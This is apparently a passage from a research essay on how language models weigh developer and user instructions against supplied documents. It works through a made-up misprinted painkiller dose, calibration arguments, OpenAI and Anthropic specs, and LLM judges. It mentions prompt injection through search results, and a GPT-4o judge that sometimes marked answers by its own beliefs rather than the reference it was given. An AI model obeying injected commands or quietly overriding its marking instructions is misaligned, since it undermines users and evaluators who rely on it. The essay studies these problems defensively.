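None of the task types in this training includes an instruction about which source to use for a fact. The results make it plausible that a trained model would follow a developer's "use only the leaflet" over a user's "ignore the leaflet", but they don't test it.

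*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (October 2026) describes a method that could be adapted to do so. It pairs two instructions for processing the same text and runs a short program for each to produce the responses. Preference training can then favour the response to the higher-ranked instruction. In a context-memory conflict, both responses are also known in advance. A developer could put "use the document" and "ignore the document" at different ranks, swap them in half of the examples, and mark "London" or "Paris" as preferred, depending on which answer follows the higher-ranked instruction.

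Other researchers have changed the number of ranks or the training goal. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks, with data and tool outputs at the bottom, which gives ten pairs of ranks that can conflict. *HIPO* (2026) trains the model to be as useful to the user as possible within the limits set by the system prompt. This training raised the system prompt's share of attention at the start of a response only from 82.2% to 82.7%, although the paper reports that it reorganises the model's focus towards the system prompt.

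### Text without authority can still be evidence

A low rank reduces the authority of a text's commands, but the model can still use its facts. In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won a basketball game. One search result contains a malicious command and another gives the score. The model should ignore the command and report the score, although both results have the lowest rank.

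Some sentences are both commands and evidence. For example, a leaflet may include an instruction to use its dose and not the dose in older leaflets. The model does not have to obey this instruction, but it is a reason to think that the recommended dose has changed. OpenAI's first rules, from 2024, allow the model to use the instruction in this way. According to the blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the rules class quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as untrusted by default, and require the model to treat any instructions in them as "information rather than instructions".

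A user can also give a text authority. Someone who asks a model to fill in a form, for example, wants it to follow an instruction on the form to write the day before the month. Wallace and colleagues trained their model never to follow instructions from web pages or tools, which they described as a simplification to refine later. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a looser rule from October 2025, which gives relevant tool outputs "implicit authority" in some cases, provided this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

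Training a model to rely more on supplied text could undo some of this protection. *Task Matters* warns that blindly following the context may make prompt injection easier. The risk depends on how the model is trained. Training can reward it for taking facts from a passage without rewarding it for obeying the passage, but a developer would need to include passages that contain commands to teach the difference.

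### A false dose in a leaflet

OpenAI says that prompt injection, leaks of private information and compliance with forbidden requests have the same cause, which is that the model may follow the wrong instruction. A false document is a different problem, because a model that relies on it can give a dangerous answer even when it follows the right instruction.

Take a made-up case in which the correct limit for a common painkiller is 8 tablets a day, but a misprint in the leaflet gives 18. A user supplies the leaflet and tells the model to use only that text. One user wants a summary of the leaflet, and another asks how many tablets to take. Three policies would produce these replies:

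| Policy | Summary | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the text | The leaflet gives a limit of 18 tablets a day. | You can take up to 18 tablets a day. |
| Reject unsupported falsehoods | The limit is 8 tablets a day. | Take no more than 8 tablets a day. |
| Give the text's answer and state the disagreement | The leaflet gives a limit of 18 tablets a day. The usual limit is 8, so this may be a misprint. | The leaflet gives 18, but the usual limit is 8. Don't take more than 8 without asking a pharmacist. |

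#### Following the text

The best argument for following the text is that the user chose it and may know something the model doesn't. The document may be newer than the model's training data, or the user may be a proofreader who needs to know what it contains, mistakes included. The model's memory is also often wrong, as GPT-5.5's was on many of the PopQA questions. A model that always follows the text is predictable, so a user who finds an error in the answer can look for it in the document.

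This argument is very strong for the summary. "The leaflet gives a limit of 18 tablets a day" is true, and a summary that changed the number to 8 would misreport the leaflet and hide the misprint from the proofreader. The argument is much weaker for the advice, because the user wants to know about the medicine, and telling them that the limit is 18 tablets a day would be false and dangerous.

It also assumes that the user chose the text. In many products, a search system chooses it, so a user who says "use the search results" hasn't vouched for any particular page. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, searched Google for unambiguous questions and found that the top ten results supported more than one answer for about 25% of them. The figure is approximate because only one person annotated each question, and an expert who checked 50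 examples agreed only moderately with the annotations about which ones contained a conflict. The paper also cites an older survey in which 22.62% of pregnant women reported finding conflicting medical information on different websites.

#### Rejecting unsupported falsehoods

Tuned models resist some false claims stated in a single sentence, even when the prompt has no instruction about sources. Pandere and colleagues call this "the calibrated response", meaning that the model trusts a claim roughly as much as the evidence justifies. The argument for it is that people usually ask questions because they want true answers, and one unsupported sentence is weak evidence against a well-known fact.

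Bayes' rule shows when this is right:

odds after reading = odds before × (probability of the sentence if the claim is true / probability of the sentence if it is false)

Whether a model should accept a statement in a source depends on how reliable both the source and the model's memory are. Suppose a leaflet is 20 times as likely to give a limit of 18 when the real limit is 18 as when it is 8. A model that initially assigns 99% probability to 8 starts with odds of 1 to 99 for 18. The leaflet raises those odds to 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%, so the model should keep to 8. A model that initially assigns only 70% probability to 8 starts with odds of 3 to 7 and ends at 60 to 7, or about 90%, so it should accept 18.

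We can't tell from Pandere and colleagues' experiment whether tuned models respond this way, because all the inserted claims are false. A model that rejected every short claim contradicting its memory would do just as well in the test, but it would also reject a true sentence about Burundi's new capital. To measure calibration, researchers would need to mix true corrections with falsehoods and see whether the model accepts more of the true ones.

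The same models followed most of the longer false passages, and Pandere and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the protection "real but narrow". Added detail is often poor evidence that a passage is true. A person who invents a new capital for Russia can also invent a royal palace there, so mentioning the palace should hardly change the odds that the claim is true.

A system could look for better evidence by comparing several documents. Liu and colleagues' annotators most often chose the answer supported by the most search results. They also considered how trustworthy each source was and whether the answer fitted their own knowledge. But at least half of the results supported the same answer in only 29% of the questions with conflicting results.

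Even a well-calibrated model would be wrong to put 8 in the summary without comment, because that figure is medically correct but misreports the leaflet.

#### Stating the disagreement

A reply that gives both the leaflet's number and the model's works for both requests. The proofreader learns what the leaflet contains and that it may be wrong, and the patient gets a warning. If the model's number is the outdated one, the user still has the leaflet's. Two of the five tasks in *Task Matters* also require both answers.

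A reply that gives advice is better if it starts with the safe limit, because someone who reads only the first few words of "The leaflet gives 18, but the usual limit is 8" may come away with the wrong number. Starting with the safe limit means the model is overruling the instruction and explaining why, rather than answering from the leaflet and adding a note.

The main objection is that such warnings may often be wrong. Suppose a set of documents contains 1,000 claims, 20 of them false, and the model is right about 90% of the subjects. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model will correctly object to 18 false claims and wrongly object to 98 true ones. Only about 16% of its warnings would be right, and users would soon stop reading them.

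One solution is to let the threshold for a warning depend on what is at stake. If q is the probability that the model's objection is right, H is the harm that a correct warning prevents, and c is the cost of a needless one, a warning is worthwhile when

q × H > (1 − q) × c

or when q is greater than c / (H + c). For the director of an obscure film, H and c might be about equal, so the model should object only if it is more than 50% sure. If an overdose is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary call to a pharmacist, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. This makes a warning about the dose easy to justify even though most of the model's objections elsewhere would be a nuisance.

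Some prompts don't allow a warning. A program may accept only a number, or a developer may have told the model to add nothing that isn't in the leaflet. A model that ranks instructions well will follow the developer, so better training on authority can make a false document more harmful. In the pharmacy example, the model could still avoid endorsing the number by attributing the limit to the leaflet and telling the user to confirm it with a pharmacist, without supplying a dose from memory. If the format allows only a number, declining to answer is safer than returning 18.

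The model should follow the instruction when writing the summary, and a short note about the misprint is useful. The instruction shouldn't stop it from warning a user who wants advice, because someone who asks for the leaflet's dose almost certainly assumes that the leaflet is correct.

### What developers say they want

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, tells them to follow a "chain of command". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction and every rule in the document has an authority level. The five levels in the September 2025 version are Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. Nobody can override Root rules in a conversation, and guidelines rank below the user's instructions. An ordinary supplied document has no level of its own.

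On August 18, 2026, OpenAI changed the *Model Spec* to clarify how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". The release notes give the subject of the change but not the rule. A false dose in a leaflet arguably counts as such a premise when the user asks for advice based on it. It less clearly counts when the user only wants a summary, because a summary doesn't presuppose that the leaflet is right.

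Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly describes what its model, Claude, should weigh in making "holistic judgments", although it also includes a few things Claude should never do. The "principals" whom Claude should help are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the end users. Someone who wrote a retrieved web page isn't among them. Anthropic can issue more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and tool integrations. These take priority over general helpfulness but should never conflict with the constitution.

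Relying on judgement makes it easier to treat the summary and the advice differently, based on what the user is trying to do. However, it also makes it harder for users and outside testers to predict what the model will do with a particular document. A fixed ranking is easier to test, but it only determines whose instruction applies, not what to do when following that instruction produces a falsehood.

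### Models that mark other models' answers

Researchers often have one language model mark another's answers, and the marking model's instructions can also conflict with the truth. *Task Matters* found that GPT-4o sometimes marked by its own beliefs when told to mark by a reference answer, as with the toothache advice. The team noticed this while building their tests and switched most tasks to multiple choice to avoid it.

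The evidence for this bias is thin. The researchers used Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which two markers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If chance agreement were 50%, GPT-4o's score of 0.79 with the human markers would mean about 5 disagreements in 50 answers, and the humans' score of 0.90 with each other would mean 2 or 3. The difference is only a few answers, and the model's beliefs may not explain all of them.

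The researchers suggest that newer models may be more biased judges, because GPT-5.2's accuracy dropped sharply when it had to ignore a plausible passage. But they didn't test GPT-5.2 as a judge, and the drop shows it followed the passage too much, which would make a judge more willing to accept a reference answer. Its lower accuracy when told to use only an implausible passage better supports their concern.

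If the bias is common, it affects each policy for handling false texts differently. A model that follows the text would seem to obey the instruction less often than it does, because the judge would mark some of its correct reports as wrong. Using the judge's marks as a training reward would do more harm, because it would teach the model to disobey the instruction. When the expected answer is a word or a number, checking for it with a program avoids this problem.

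A model that rejects falsehoods would score higher than it should, especially if the judge learned the same facts and the same mistakes. An outdated judge that treats Bujumbura as Burundi's political capital would give a good score to a model that rejected the correct update. Developers who want to reward truth therefore need to check the facts without relying on the judge's memory.

Replies that state the disagreement are the hardest to mark. A judge with 18 as its reference answer might accept the reply because it includes 18, or reject it because it also includes 8. Giving two marks would solve this, one for whether the reply reports the leaflet correctly and one for whether its warning is justified. Judges could also keep their own warnings separate from their marks. In the toothache case, a field for warnings would have let GPT-4o give the mark its instructions called for and still flag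 the motor oil.
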